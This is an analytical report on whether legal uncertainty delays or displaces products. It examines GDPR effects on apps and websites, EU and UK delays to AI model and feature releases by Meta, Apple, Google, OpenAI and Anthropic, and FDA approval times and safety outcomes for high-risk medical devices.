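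In *The Impact of the EU General Data Protection Regulation on Product Innovation*, Blind, Niebel and Rammer (2023) used the German innovation survey and a version of difference-in-differences that compares firms with similar characteristics. They found that firms shifted substantially from radical innovation, meaning entirely new products, to incremental improvements. They argue that compliance took resources away from new products, while reorganizing data to comply gave firms opportunities to improve existing ones.

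Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen suggest that the shift toward improving existing products may partly reflect uncertainty about how to comply. This is plausible because an improved product can often rely on uses of data that the firm has already justified, whereas a new one raises new legal questions. But *The Impact of the EU General Data Protection Regulation on Innovation* (Rammer, Blind and Niebel, 2022), an earlier version of the study, found the same shift among firms that said the GDPR had complicated their innovation and among the much smaller group that said it had helped. Uncertainty alone would not easily explain the shift in the second group. The earlier version also found that total innovation activity rose. The firms changed what they worked on but stayed under the same authorities, so the shift is not displacement.

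### Websites dropped their vendors, then took them back

Websites rely on outside vendors to sell advertising, count visitors and play videos, and each vendor receives some data about the visitor. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, recorded the vendors on more than 27,000 popular websites throughout 2018, using a connection that appeared to come from France. One week after the GDPR took effect, sites were using 15% fewer vendors, and three-quarters of that drop came within two days of the deadline. By the end of the year, total vendor use was back to its earlier level. Advertising vendors, which regulators had criticized most, were the only type still used less than before, down 6% in December after an initial fall of 24%.

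This rebound is some of the best GDPR evidence on uncertainty, because the text of the law did not change between May and December. During those months, websites learned that no authority was fining anyone in their industry. The first such fines came in December 2020, when the French authority fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million over cookies, the small files that let a site or vendor recognize a returning browser. Johnson and colleagues think websites were probably unsure how, and how much, to comply. In Craswell and Calfee's terms, websites over-complied while a breach might have been ruinous, then relaxed as the odds of a penalty fell.

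Some of the rebound may have had other causes. Websites had been adding vendors for more than a decade, so a return to May's level did not completely reverse the law's effect. Some sites also adopted tools for requesting consent, which let them bring vendors back lawfully, but this explains less than 2% of the recovery. The episode is better evidence about doubts over enforcement than about vague wording. It is also evidence against the idea that uncertainty pushes firms toward less scrutiny, since websites were most careful when they knew least about what the authorities would do.

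Websites that cut vendors were more likely to keep the largest ones, especially Google and Facebook. Concentration in the vendor market rose by 17% within a week, then also returned to its earlier level. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, found a rise of only about 1.7%. They used a broader set of websites and collected data from servers in California, so their visits appeared to come from the US. Both teams found that Google gained relative to its rivals.

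Whether that counts as displacement is debatable. Google and Facebook attract more regulatory attention than an obscure advertising firm, so in one sense the data moved toward scrutiny. But Peukert and colleagues point out that the GDPR made sharing data within one company less risky than sharing it between companies. Researchers can see a website contact an outside vendor but cannot see data pass between two departments of Google.

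### Websites the law did not cover

Peukert and colleagues followed 110,706 websites from May 2017 to November 2018 and sorted them into four groups by location and audience. The GDPR covered every group except websites outside the EU with no EU audience. The table shows how the number of third-party domains a site contacted changed as soon as the law took effect.

| Website | Does the GDPR apply? | All outside domains | Domains that set cookies |
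|---|---|---|---|
| In the EU, EU audience | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| In the EU, other audience | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Outside the EU, EU audience | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Outside the EU, other audience | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

Even websites that the law did not cover cut back, an instance of what legal scholars call the Brussels effect. Peukert and colleagues suggest that running one version of a website is cheaper than running two, that some firms expected similar laws at home, and that others wanted to be able to enter Europe later. Uncertainty may also have contributed. The law applies to foreign websites that target Europeans, and authorities judge this case by case from factors such as language, currency and marketing. Firms outside the EU could not be sure whether the law covered them, and some may have complied just in case.

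This is the reverse of displacement, because a strict and partly unclear law led firms outside its reach to collect less data. But the effect was small, and websites not covered by the law were using cookies at their earlier level again by the autumn. The researchers had no comparison group that the law did not affect, so they rely on the sudden break in May 2018. Their case is stronger because piracy websites, which have little reason to care about data protection law, showed no significant change.

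### Websites that shut Europeans out

When the GDPR took effect, several American newspapers, including the *Los Angeles Times* and the *Chicago Tribune*, blocked visitors from the EU. Europe had never been a large market for most of them.

The size of the fines helps explain the choice. A publisher with a turnover of €100 million that earns 1% of it from European readers makes €1 million a year from them and risks a fine of up to €20 million. At a 5% chance of the maximum fine, the expected fine equals a year's European revenue. Johnson and colleagues found that, among websites that stayed open, those with a small share of EU visitors cut more vendors than those with a large share or none. They suspect that fines based on worldwide turnover are the reason.

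A local newspaper in Illinois could reasonably doubt whether it was offering a service to Europeans, and blocking them removed the doubt. But a publisher that knew the GDPR applied might also have blocked Europeans, if asking for consent and auditing its vendors would have cost more than those readers brought in. Knowing how many publishers reopened to Europeans after the EU's data protection authorities issued guidance on the law's territorial scope in 2019 would help tell the two motives apart.

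Blocking European visitors probably pushed few readers to sites outside the GDPR. A reader in Lyon who lost access to the *Chicago Tribune* most likely went to another news site that the GDPR covered, and so lost some choice but kept the GDPR's protection. The effect could be different for a product with fewer lawful substitutes.

### The losses that the law intended

Defenders of the GDPR can reply that some of these losses show the law is working. Its data minimization principle requires firms to collect no more personal data than they need, so it may be a success when an intrusive app closes or a website drops a tracker.

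Of the apps available just before the GDPR took effect, 29.7% of those that asked for a sensitive permission, such as access to contacts or location, left the market within a quarter, compared with 15.6% of those that asked for none. The share of new apps that asked for a sensitive permission fell from about 50% to 44%, although part of that drop continued an older trend. On the web, vendors that had disclosed collecting personal data lost about 6% of the websites' requests, and websites covered by the GDPR made a lasting cut in third-party cookies. The Oxford researchers say many of the apps Google removed were probably outdated, copied or of low quality.

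Some apparent losses may not be real. Goldberg notes in *Balancing Act* that a website may record fewer visits after a privacy law because fewer people came or because fewer agreed to be counted. In the second case, the business is unharmed and the visitors have the privacy the law promised.

However, launches of apps that went on to reach 100,000 installations fell by 40%, almost as much as launches overall, so Europe did not lose only its worst apps. Janßen and colleagues estimate that the missing launches will eventually cost each user about $28.74 a year, while the reduction in sensitive permissions is worth between $1.13 and $11.25. But they have little confidence in the dollar value of their estimate. If developers can partly predict which apps will succeed, the overall loss also falls from 32% of consumers' benefit to 17.5%, which would reduce the $28.74 to roughly $16, not far above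 the highest value for the privacy gain.

The figures also overstate how well websites complied. Most websites that asked for consent made refusing harder than accepting, and some loaded cookies before visitors answered. Dropping a vendor for a few weeks and then restoring it behind such a banner does little to improve privacy.

### Why the studies cannot separate unclear law from costly law

Difference-in-differences measures everything that changed for one group and not for the other. In May 2018, European firms faced new duties, uncertainty about those duties and the threat of much larger fines all at once, so the method estimates only their combined effect. Kommerskollegium's *The GDPR and International Trade* (2025), an analysis by Sweden's trade agency, accordingly attributes both regulatory uncertainty and high compliance costs to the law.

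The GDPR may still let researchers study differences in clarity while legal duties stay the same, because one text applies across the EU but national authorities interpret it. Decarolis and Firullo argue in *Unlocking Growth* that diverging interpretations create uncertainty and that authorities also differ in how intensively they supervise. A researcher could compare similar firms whose lead authorities gave early, detailed guidance with firms whose authorities gave none. But an authority with the staff to write guidance may also have the staff to investigate, which would make the effects of clarity and enforcement hard to separate. In a survey by the EU's central privacy body, 21 of 30 national authorities said they did not have enough staff, money or technology.

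The evidence on AI firms is thinner. Peukert and colleagues cite a 2020 study by James Bessen and others, which found that AI start-ups diverted limited resources to dealing with the GDPR. This does not show whether they spent those resources on meeting its duties or on advice about what the duties were.

European ventures lost little funding relative to ventures elsewhere in the two years after the EU adopted the GDPR, and much more once it applied. Stable investment before the AI Act's high-risk duties begin would therefore be weak evidence that the Act will have little effect. The Act will be harder to study until then, because any earlier change in investment can reflect only what investors expect.

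## Are AI models withheld from Europe because the law is unclear?

Large AI developers release most of their models in Europe at the same time as in the United States. When they don't, they usually blame European law. The GDPR studies had to infer the law's effect from apps that vanished and deals that never happened, but a researcher can compare the dates when each market got access to an AI model.

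The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a UK research organization, made that comparison in *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published in June 2026. The paper covers 375 releases of large language models, the technology behind chatbots, by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026.

### How often models arrive late

GovAI took the US release as its baseline and looked for models that reached the EU or the UK later, or never.

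| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or withheld, all four companies | 11% | 7% |
| Releases delayed or withheld, Meta only | about 26% | about 15% |
| Wait for the model ranked best in the world at the time | 71 days, once | none |

GovAI lists 68 delays and non-releases. This figure appears to combine the two markets, because 11% of 375 is about 41 and 7% is about 26, roughly 68 together. A model delayed or withheld in both would then count twice, so the number of different models could be from about 41 to 68.

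The researchers judged regulation to be the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases, though not necessarily the only one. They attributed nine to other factors, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product, which leaves three without an assigned cause. If the 68 cases combine both markets, regulation was the main cause of a delay in about 7.5% of the 750 possible cases (375 releases in two markets).

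GovAI calls these attributions tentative. It looked for the most likely reason in public sources, which reflect what companies choose to disclose. A company has some incentive to blame a regulator rather than admit that it lacked chips or that its product wasn't ready. It may also keep quiet about legal doubts, since announcing them could attract an investigation. The figure of 56 is therefore much less reliable than the 11% and 7%, which depend on launch dates rather than on explanations.

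Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially where companies had trained a model on personal data. Image, audio and live video features faced more difficulty than text features. GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU AI Act had caused any delay. Figueiredo (2026) reports this finding in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*.

A simple count gives a minor update the same weight as a flagship model. GovAI therefore also checked access to whichever model ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The UK never had to wait for the top-ranked model. The EU waited once, for Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in March 2024. People in the EU could not use it in Anthropic's web app for 71 days, although developers there could build it into their own software from the first day.

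Anthropic's developer service reached Europe before its app, and concern about data protection could explain why. In the app, Anthropic collects what European consumers type and is responsible for it under the GDPR. When another business builds the model into a product, that business takes on much of the responsibility toward its customers. But a young company without enough staff to launch a consumer product in 27 countries might have launched in the same order.

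Meta's high rate also has several possible explanations. It wanted to train on its own users' posts, which directly raises data protection questions. It published the weights of many models, which let anyone run those models on their own computers. A company cannot recall weights that people have downloaded, so under real-options reasoning it has more cause to wait. Finally, Meta had more reason than most to fear a fine. *AI at Risk in the EU* (Arnal, 2025) cites the Irish data protection authority's report for 2023, in which that authority accounted for 87% of GDPR fines across the EU, most of them against Meta. Meta may therefore have held back more models because it expected tougher enforcement, not because it understood the law less well than Google did.

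The dataset leaves out small developers, and Arnal argues that they suffer most from unclear rules because they cannot afford to interpret the rules or fight a regulator in court. It also starts one month after the GDPR took effect, so it has no earlier period for comparison, and the UK is the best available benchmark.

### Nearly the same law, with one regulator or 46

The UK kept the GDPR nearly unchanged when it left the EU, including the legal grounds for using personal data and the maximum fine as a share of turnover. A single authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), interprets the UK version, while Arnal counts up to 46 that can interpret the EU version: 27 national authorities, 16 in the German states, and those of Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. She reports that some disagree on basic questions, such as the right legal ground for using personal data in a clinical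 trial, and that some don't follow the guidelines of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which is supposed to coordinate them.

The EU had about 15 more delayed or withheld releases than the UK. If only the text of the law mattered, delays should be about equally common in both markets. At least that many releases, about 4% of the total, must have reached the UK on time but not the EU, and the number is larger if some models were late only in the UK. GovAI attributes the difference to the EU's slower clarification of how data protection law applies to language models and to more aggressive enforcement there.

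Arnal's main example shows the difference in speed. In May 2024 Meta told its European users that it would train its Llama models on their Facebook and Instagram posts going back to 2007, though not on private chats. It relied on the "legitimate interest" ground rather than consent, and let people object. On June 6 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, asked 11 national authorities to stop the plan before it took effect on June 26. The Irish authority, Meta's lead regulator in the EU, asked the company to wait, and Meta announced a pause on June 14. It paused in the UK too.

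In the UK, Meta talked to the ICO, made it simpler for users to object and gave them longer to do so. On September 13, three months after the pause, it announced that it would go ahead there. In the EU, the Irish authority referred the legal questions to the EDPB, which did not publish an opinion until December 17.

The EDPB's opinion confirmed that legitimate interest could justify training an AI model, but it left much open, including how national authorities would apply its three-step test in each case. To pass, a company must identify its interest, show that it needs the data, and show that people's rights do not outweigh that interest. The last step depends partly on whether people could reasonably have expected this use of their data. The EDPB also warned that a model trained on unlawfully used data might itself be unlawful to use unless it was truly anonymous. Arnal considers the opinion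 reasonable and concludes that the EU's problem is how the GDPR is implemented, not the GDPR itself.

Later events mostly support her account. In April 2025 Meta announced that it would resume its plans in the EU, and a month later a German court refused a consumer group's request to stop it. Meta began training on Europeans' posts in late May 2025, on the same legal ground as in its original plan. The pause had lasted more than eleven months in the EU and three in the UK. Since Meta ended up doing roughly what it had first proposed, under a law that had not changed, the delay seems to have come from uncertainty about the law rather than its strictness.

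Two details weaken that reading. First, the ICO did not formally approve Meta's plan, and the company still had to show that it complied. Meta therefore gained no certainty about what the law meant in the UK, only good reason to think that the regulator would not stop it. Second, Meta paused because a regulator asked it to, not because it found the law unclear. The pause was a result of scrutiny, and a regulator may need more time for some questions than for others. In the UK, such a pause led to a simpler way for users to object and more time to do so.

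The broader gap between 11% and 7% has other possible causes. GovAI's explanation includes tougher enforcement, and a company that understands a rule may still launch later where a penalty is more likely. Italy's authority temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023 and moved to block the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in early 2025, while the French and Spanish authorities only opened investigations into DeepSeek. Developers could conclude that enforcement in the EU is both harsher and less predictable than in the UK, and launch dates don't show which of the two caused a delay. Language matters too, because an English-language product is ready for the UK immediately but not for most of the EU.

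The EU has more than six times as many people as the UK, so a company gives up more revenue by delaying a launch there. Other things being equal, it should launch in the EU first. The EU still waits more often than the UK, which suggests that the obstacle is substantial.

British rules were also unclear for a time, so the 7% doesn't measure how common delays would be under perfectly clear law. Some companies probably treat the UK and the EU as one launch region and delay British releases because of doubts about the EU. The gap between the two rates could therefore understate the effect of uncertainty, although tougher enforcement and translation widen the gap. A better test would compare the gap before and after December 2024, when the EDPB's opinion clarified the law somewhat without changing it. If uncertainty was the main cause, EU delays should have fallen toward the British rate afterward.

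### Llama and Apple Intelligence

Meta took a harder line with Llama models that can interpret images as well as text. In July 2024, a month after the pause, it told the news site Axios that it would not release them in the EU because of "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". It would still release text-only models there, and both kinds in the UK. When the first image-reading Llama models came out that September, the license denied them to people and companies based in the EU, but it did not bar Europeans from using finished products built on them. An American firm could therefore build an image-reading assistant with Llama and sell it in Paris, but a French firm could not build the same product.

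Meta kept the exclusion after much of the uncertainty had been resolved, repeating it in the Llama 4 license in April 2025. This was four months after the EDPB's opinion and the same month Meta announced it would resume training on Europeans' posts. Every Llama 4 model could read images, so the exclusion now covered the whole family. If doubt about training data had been the only problem, the opinion should have helped. It may have been too general to settle Meta's doubts about photographs, or Meta may have understood the requirements well enough by then and not wanted to meet them.

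In June 2024, Apple said that "regulatory uncertainties brought about by the Digital Markets Act" would probably keep Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, off European iPhones that year. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is an EU competition law for the largest technology platforms. Among other things, it requires them to give rival products the same access to their operating systems as their own products have. Apple did not know how this would apply to an AI built into the phone. American iPhone users got the first features in October 2024, and EU users got them on March 31, 2025, when Apple also added several European languages.

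Mac users in the EU could use Apple Intelligence in English from October, five months before iPhone users could, so the iPhone release was probably not waiting for the new languages that arrived with it. The law does seem to explain the delay, because the DMA's access rules apply to the iPhone's operating system and not to the Mac's. Apple announced the European date at the time of the American launch, four months after it had cited uncertainty, and legislators had not amended the DMA in the meantime. Apple may have learned enough from the Commission to go ahead, or it may have decided that the risk was smaller than it had first suggested.

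Several other products followed the same course. In January 2025 Fortune (2025) listed OpenAI's video generator Sora, Google's Gemini, Meta's AI assistant, Microsoft's Copilot and Apple's features as launches that Europe's "stringent legal landscape" had hindered. Within ten weeks Sora, Meta's assistant and Apple's features were all available in the EU. If anything, European law had become stricter in those weeks, because the AI Act's first bans had begun to apply.

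These late launches suggest that strict rules are not the whole explanation. Legal uncertainty would explain them better, but so would ordinary compliance work. A company that knows exactly what the GDPR requires still has to write a risk assessment and build tools that let users object to the processing of their data. If it does this only after the American launch, the product will reach Europe a few months late even if the rules are clear. Sora also launched late in the UK, which suggests that slow clarification by EU authorities was not the main cause of its delay.

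### Do companies blame unclear law to win concessions?

A company that withholds a product can tell its customers that the regulator is to blame, and it may hope that they will put pressure on the regulator. The company loses little by doing this if it was going to launch late anyway, and a vague complaint about uncertainty is hard to disprove. But the longer it withholds the product, the more European users may get used to a competitor's.

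Meta's conduct gives some support to this suspicion. When it paused its training plans in June 2024, it said it could not launch its AI assistant in Europe for the time being, because an assistant without local data would be second-rate. In August, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and Spotify's Daniel Ek published a joint appeal to the EU to remove regulatory uncertainty around open AI models. In March 2025, Meta launched a text-only version of the assistant in Europe, two months before it began training on Europeans' posts. Meta may have changed its mind about how good the product had to be, but its claim that it could not launch without local data was at least too strong.

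The clearest recent dispute concerns Siri AI, a new version of Apple's voice assistant that can act inside other apps. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) announced on June 8, 2026 that iPhone and iPad users in the EU would not get it with that year's software. Apple argued that the Commission's "extreme interpretation" of the DMA would force it to let any AI assistant read and send a user's messages, make purchases and control other apps as soon as Siri AI launched. Attackers can hijack such assistants to steal passwords or delete files. Apple had designed an intermediary, the Trusted System Agent, to give rival assistants safe access to the same functions. It wanted to launch Siri AI at once and introduce the intermediary over 18 months, but the Commission refused.

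The Commission gives a different account. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that nothing in the DMA prevented Apple from launching new products and that the decision was Apple's alone, according to ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026). Regnier said Apple had asked for an 18-month exemption instead of looking for a lawful solution, and that no other assistant would have had an equal chance with iPhone users during that time. An EU official quoted by MacRumors (2026) said that Apple's plan could have entrenched Siri AI for two years or more before rivals could compete. By contrast, the official said, Google had made changes to Android that led the Commission to open a formal consultation on how it could comply.

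Bloomberg's Mark Gurman interprets Siri AI's delay in Europe as an attempt to influence the Commission, according to van Genabith's *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa* (2026). In early October, his best case was a further delay of about five months. *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026), a November 2 post on the German technology blog mobiFlip, calls the law a pretext. It argues that Apple could have launched without certain extras, as Google does with Gemini, and that Siri AI was probably unfinished and still lacked many languages.

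Apple said EU users would get Siri AI on Macs and on its Vision Pro headset, which is evidence against the claim that the product wasn't ready. A missing language or an unfinished feature would have held it back on those devices too. Apple withheld it only from iPhones and iPads, where the DMA requires equal access, and from the Apple Watch, which needs a paired iPhone. So the DMA affected the decision, although Apple could be both responding to the law and trying to change it.

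Siri AI is nevertheless a poor example of a product withheld because of legal uncertainty. After months of talks, Apple knew what the Commission wanted and described it in detail. Apple complained in 2024 that the rules were unclear, but in 2026 that they were too demanding. A more lenient rule, or a technical solution that both sides accept, might bring Siri AI to European iPhones, but a clearer rule would not.

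Complaints about vague rules can be sincere, as Baker and Raskolnikov's theory implies. Meta later started training and Apple launched its first AI features, which suggests that their earlier doubts were at least partly real. Companies that are bargaining can also exaggerate how often regulation is the cause, which would inflate GovAI's count of 56 cases. Bargaining doesn't easily explain why the same companies launched on time more often in the UK, unless they were pressuring only Brussels. Meta may have been doing that, since it launched its image-reading models in the UK but not the EU and campaigned publicly for looser EU rules.

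### From European law to American security policy

Delays became rarer over the eight years. GovAI suggests that the companies changed from research organizations into commercial ones, with experienced compliance staff and stronger reasons to sell everywhere, and that regulators clarified how data protection law applies to AI services. The first change would have reduced delays in both markets, while the second would have reduced them more in the EU, where clarification came later. The overall decline is compatible with either explanation.

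In the first five months of 2026, GovAI found no case in which the EU or the UK got a publicly released model late or not at all. However, the most capable models were no longer always public. OpenAI and Anthropic offered some of them, including GPT 5.5 Cyber, GPT Rosalind and Claude Mythos, only to organizations they had approved through trusted-access programs. US export controls then led Anthropic to pull Fable, which had been widely available, and the limited version of Mythos. GovAI concludes that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than European regulation is.

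The arrangement is a problem for European public bodies as well as companies. In June 2026, Anthropic released a new version, Mythos 5, to a limited number of approved partners. The model is unusually good at finding weaknesses in computer systems, which is useful for both defending and attacking networks. Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic had promised access that month to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. According to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026), ENISA received it only in September and still had no access to a newer version, 5.1.

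European law probably did not cause ENISA's wait for Anthropic's Mythos model. The agency already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic face the same EU rules but gave the agency access at different times. The delay also reversed the usual concern about regulation, because the agency had to negotiate with Anthropic to examine a risky model, and Anthropic chose who could test it.

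Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties applied for a year before that without these penalties, so the absence of delays up to May 2026 is weak evidence of how developers will respond now.

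The best-documented delays since August have other causes. Apple announced its decision on Siri AI in June and blamed the DMA. Markeviciute, in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, expects any effects of the DMA and the AI Act to emerge over the coming years. She also notes that the EU is reviewing its copyright rules, including those in the AI Act, and warns that a rigid approach could keep more advanced models out. The European Parliament was considering a proposal to make data protection rules more workable for AI, which could remove some of the legal uncertainty behind the earlier delays.

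A delay caused by the AI Act should look different from the one that affected Claude 3 Opus. The Act's duties apply to a model whether a company offers it in an app or sells it to developers, so a company worried about them would have reason to delay both. The UK, which has no equivalent law, should get the model on time. If the app were late but the developer service were on time, that would suggest data protection was the cause.

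## Did unclear device rules change where and how medical devices were launched?

Medical device makers were choosing where to launch first long before AI companies were. For years, makers of high-risk devices usually launched in Europe first and in the United States much later, and many blamed an unpredictable FDA. After the EU adopted stricter rules, manufacturers began to make the same complaint about Europe. The FDA publishes approval dates for high-risk devices, so economists can use them to check some of these complaints.

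### Why high-risk devices reached Europe first

To sell a pacemaker or an artificial heart valve in the US, a company needs premarket approval. It first gets the FDA's permission to run a clinical study, then files an application with the study's results and details of the device's manufacture and labeling. The FDA usually asks for more information at least twice before deciding.

Device makers are mainly uncertain about what kind of study the FDA will accept. Makers of new drugs normally run three phases of randomized trials, but devices vary too much for one template. US rules therefore also allow partly controlled studies and trials without matched controls. Stern's doctoral dissertation, *Essays in the Economics of Health Care* (2014), gives the example of Acorn Cardiovascular, whose device helped shrink enlarged hearts. The company believed it was close to approval in 2002, but the FDA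 recommended a much larger trial, which took three more years and cost $30 million.

In the EU, a device maker hires a notified body, which is usually private, and can sell in every member state once that body certifies the device. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2015) explains that notified bodies certified only a device's safety performance, while the FDA also required proof that it was effective, which often meant a large randomized trial.

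The resulting gap between European and US approval lasted years. *Regulation and Access to Innovative Medical Technologies* (2012), which drew partly on data from members of a Californian industry association, compared approval dates for 172 devices that received premarket approval between 2000 and 2011. European patients got them an average of 43 months earlier than US patients. Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister (2014), in *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices*, found a gap of three to seven years for devices used in ten heart and blood-vessel procedures. Only seven of the 27 devices they examined had US approval.

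The gap alone does not prove that American rules pushed launches abroad, but the 2012 study offers a better sign of a shift. Devices with no European equivalent received 24% of premarket approvals between 2000 and 2007, but only 15% between 2008 and 2011. The study suggests that companies were increasingly choosing innovations that would serve European markets.

The gap depended heavily on how much evidence the FDA required. Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, studied 309 heart, orthopedic and neurological devices approved in the EU between 2005 and 2010. The median gap was 36.3 months for devices that needed a new premarket approval in the US, but the gap was one month for those that could take the lighter 510(k) route, according to TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts*, a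 news report on the study. Companies were evidently not avoiding the FDA in general, which suggests that the strictness of premarket approval was the main obstacle. But premarket approval is also the route on which the FDA's demands are hardest to predict.

Manufacturers interviewed for the 2012 study said a primary cause of delay was the FDA's uncertainty about what an application should contain. Some said that after the review began, the agency asked for different clinical data than it had in earlier meetings. More than half of the gap arose before the FDA had received an application. *FDA Impact on U.S. Medical Technology Innovation* (2010), a survey of more than 200 companies, called the American process "unpredictable, inefficient, and expensive". Both publications relied heavily on the accounts of companies that wanted faster approval.

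### How much delay did unclear procedure cause?

Stern tested the complaint using FDA records on 847 high-risk devices for which companies filed applications between 1977 and 2007. This study is the source of the one-third figure that Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen cite. The devices fall into 249 product codes, the FDA's narrow categories for devices with the same technology and use, such as silicone breast implants. Stern compared the first device in each code with the first follower, meaning the first device whose maker applied after the FDA had approved the pioneer. Pioneers spent 34%, or 7.2 months, longer under review than first followers. The second, third and fourth devices in a code did not take significantly longer than later ones.

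Drugs showed the opposite pattern. Among 693 new drugs from the same period, each later drug for a given disease group took about 2% longer to win approval than the one before it. Stern argues that the FDA prefers to approve a first treatment quickly, and can do so for drugs because it has specified in detail what an application must contain. For devices, uncertainty about how to judge the first product outweighs that preference.

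The 7.2-month delay equals 16% to 21% of the time a pioneer can expect to be alone on the market, which averages 3.8 years, or 2.8 years for heart devices. Stern estimates that tying up capital during the delay costs about $6.7 million or more, over 7% of the cost of bringing a high-risk device to market.

Stern used the FDA's device categories to separate the effect of unclear procedure from that of new technology. The agency approved the first implantable defibrillator, which corrects dangerous heart rhythms, in 1984. From 1997 it gave some later models their own product codes because of design changes, such as a second electrode. Each new code had its own first device, even though reviewers already knew how defibrillators worked.

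Stern sorted heart devices into eight functions, such as pacemakers, stents and defibrillators, and estimated the effect of being first in a product code separately from the effect of being first in a function. Being first in a code added 5.3 to 7.2 months, while being first in a function had no detectable effect, so Stern concludes that technological novelty plays a very limited role. This test is weaker than the main result because only eight devices could be first in a function, and the margin of error on that estimate is about 11 months in either direction. A redesigned device may also raise real safety questions even when reviewers know the underlying technology.

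Published guidance provides a more direct test of the effect of clear rules. After reviewing several devices of one type, the FDA sometimes issues a document that sets out what data an application should include and how reviewers will assess it. For example, the FDA received its first application for a drug-coated stent (a mesh tube that holds an artery open and releases medicine) in 2002 but published guidance only in 2008, after clearing four such stents. Stern examined four of these guidance documents, which covered nine product codes.

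| Type of heart device | Guidance published | Average months to approval before | Average months to approval after | Devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-coated stents | March 2008 | 15.4 | 8.8 | 9 |
| Intravascular stents | April 2010 | 13.5 | 8.0 | 42 |
| Heart valves | January 2010 | 11.8 | 9.0 | 6 |
| Catheter ablation devices | August 2008 | 14.3 | 9.4 | 7 |

Stern estimates that guidance shortened approval times by about 40% on average, or 6.1 months. The FDA's growing experience probably doesn't explain this, because in the main sample approval times did not keep falling after the first device in a code.

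The sample is small, though, with only 15 devices after guidance. Stern ended the main sample with applications from 2007 to avoid including only the fastest of the recent reviews, but the guidance test uses later applications. If some slow ones were still pending, the improvement would look larger than it was. Approval times also don't show whether the FDA relaxed its requirements when it wrote them down. Even so, this is some of the best available evidence that unclear requirements, as distinct from strict ones, delay products.

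Unclear procedure also seems to affect which firms go first. In heart devices, the share of financially constrained firms was 25% to 52% lower among pioneers than among followers, depending on how Stern defined constraint. The published article, *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), describes the same pattern for small firms. Long delays hurt firms more when borrowing is expensive, as real-options theory would suggest. But small firms might avoid new categories anyway because the research costs more.

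This changes what firms launch but doesn't move them away from scrutiny, because a small company that lets a rival go first and then enters the same product code still needs premarket approval. Stern's data include only FDA-approved devices, so they can't be used to count the companies that abandoned a device or sold it only in Europe.

The pioneer's extra 7.2 months are about one-sixth of the 43-month gap between European and American approval. Uncertainty probably also lengthened the period before the application, which Stern does not measure. But much of the gap would likely have remained even if the rules had been perfectly clear, because companies would still have had to run the trials.

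### What launching first in Europe meant for patients

The early European launches are a case of displacement if European patients received devices that had less outside review than American rules required. Hwang and colleagues looked for signs of harm in 309 devices, of which 129 won EU approval before US approval, 77 won US approval first, and 103 had no US approval. By January 2016, safety alerts or recalls had affected 27% of the 232 devices approved first or only in the EU, compared with 14% of those approved first in the US. After adjusting for time, type of device, regulatory route and company size, they estimated that EU-first devices had 2.9 times the risk of an alert or recall, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 6.2.

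Lighter checks may not be the whole reason, because companies may have taken their riskiest designs to Europe first to avoid the heavier testing those designs needed in the US. Recall rates reflect the danger of the device as well as the quality of the review. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) studied 28,556 American devices in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* and found that those with premarket approval had 2.7 times the recall risk of those that took the lighter 510(k) route, presumably because the FDA requires premarket approval for riskier devices. Hwang and colleagues adjusted for the regulatory route, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

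A more recent sample points weakly in the same direction. In *Market of First Launch for High-Risk Therapeutic Medical Devices*, Kadakia, Lalani and colleagues (2024) found that 31.5% of devices launched abroad first were recalled after FDA approval, compared with 19.6% of devices launched in the US first. Only 46 devices in the sample were launched in the US first, so chance could explain the difference. Kadakia and colleagues also write that earlier studies found greater risks for US-first devices, but they cite Hwang and colleagues, who found the opposite.

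The industry's 2012 study concluded that Europeans were not "guinea pigs", because only two of the recently approved devices it checked had recalls or safety problems between their European and American approvals. But the sample included only devices that later won FDA approval, so it excluded any that failed in Europe and never reached the US.

Grennan and Town asked whether patients gained more from early access than they lost from having less evidence. They studied coronary stents, which hold open heart arteries, using monthly prices and purchases at American and European hospitals from 2004 to 2013. European doctors could choose among 39 stents on average and American doctors among 11. Stents sold in both markets reached Europe ten months earlier. However, only 20% of the stents sold just in the EU had a published clinical trial, compared with 85% of FDA-approved stents. Trials of the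 FDA-approved stents were also 4.7 times as large, and recruiting the extra patients took about nine more months.

European doctors could use some stents while American trials of them were still under way. After those stents launched in Europe, average use rose and month-to-month swings in use shrank, as one would expect if doctors were learning from the trials. Stents outside American trials showed neither change. Grennan and Town found that doctors learned almost nothing about quality from using the stents, since nobody systematically linked each stent to how the patient fared afterward. They assume that companies chose stents for American trials because they expected them to sell well, not because their quality was especially uncertain. Both groups showed similar uncertainty at launch, which supports this assumption.

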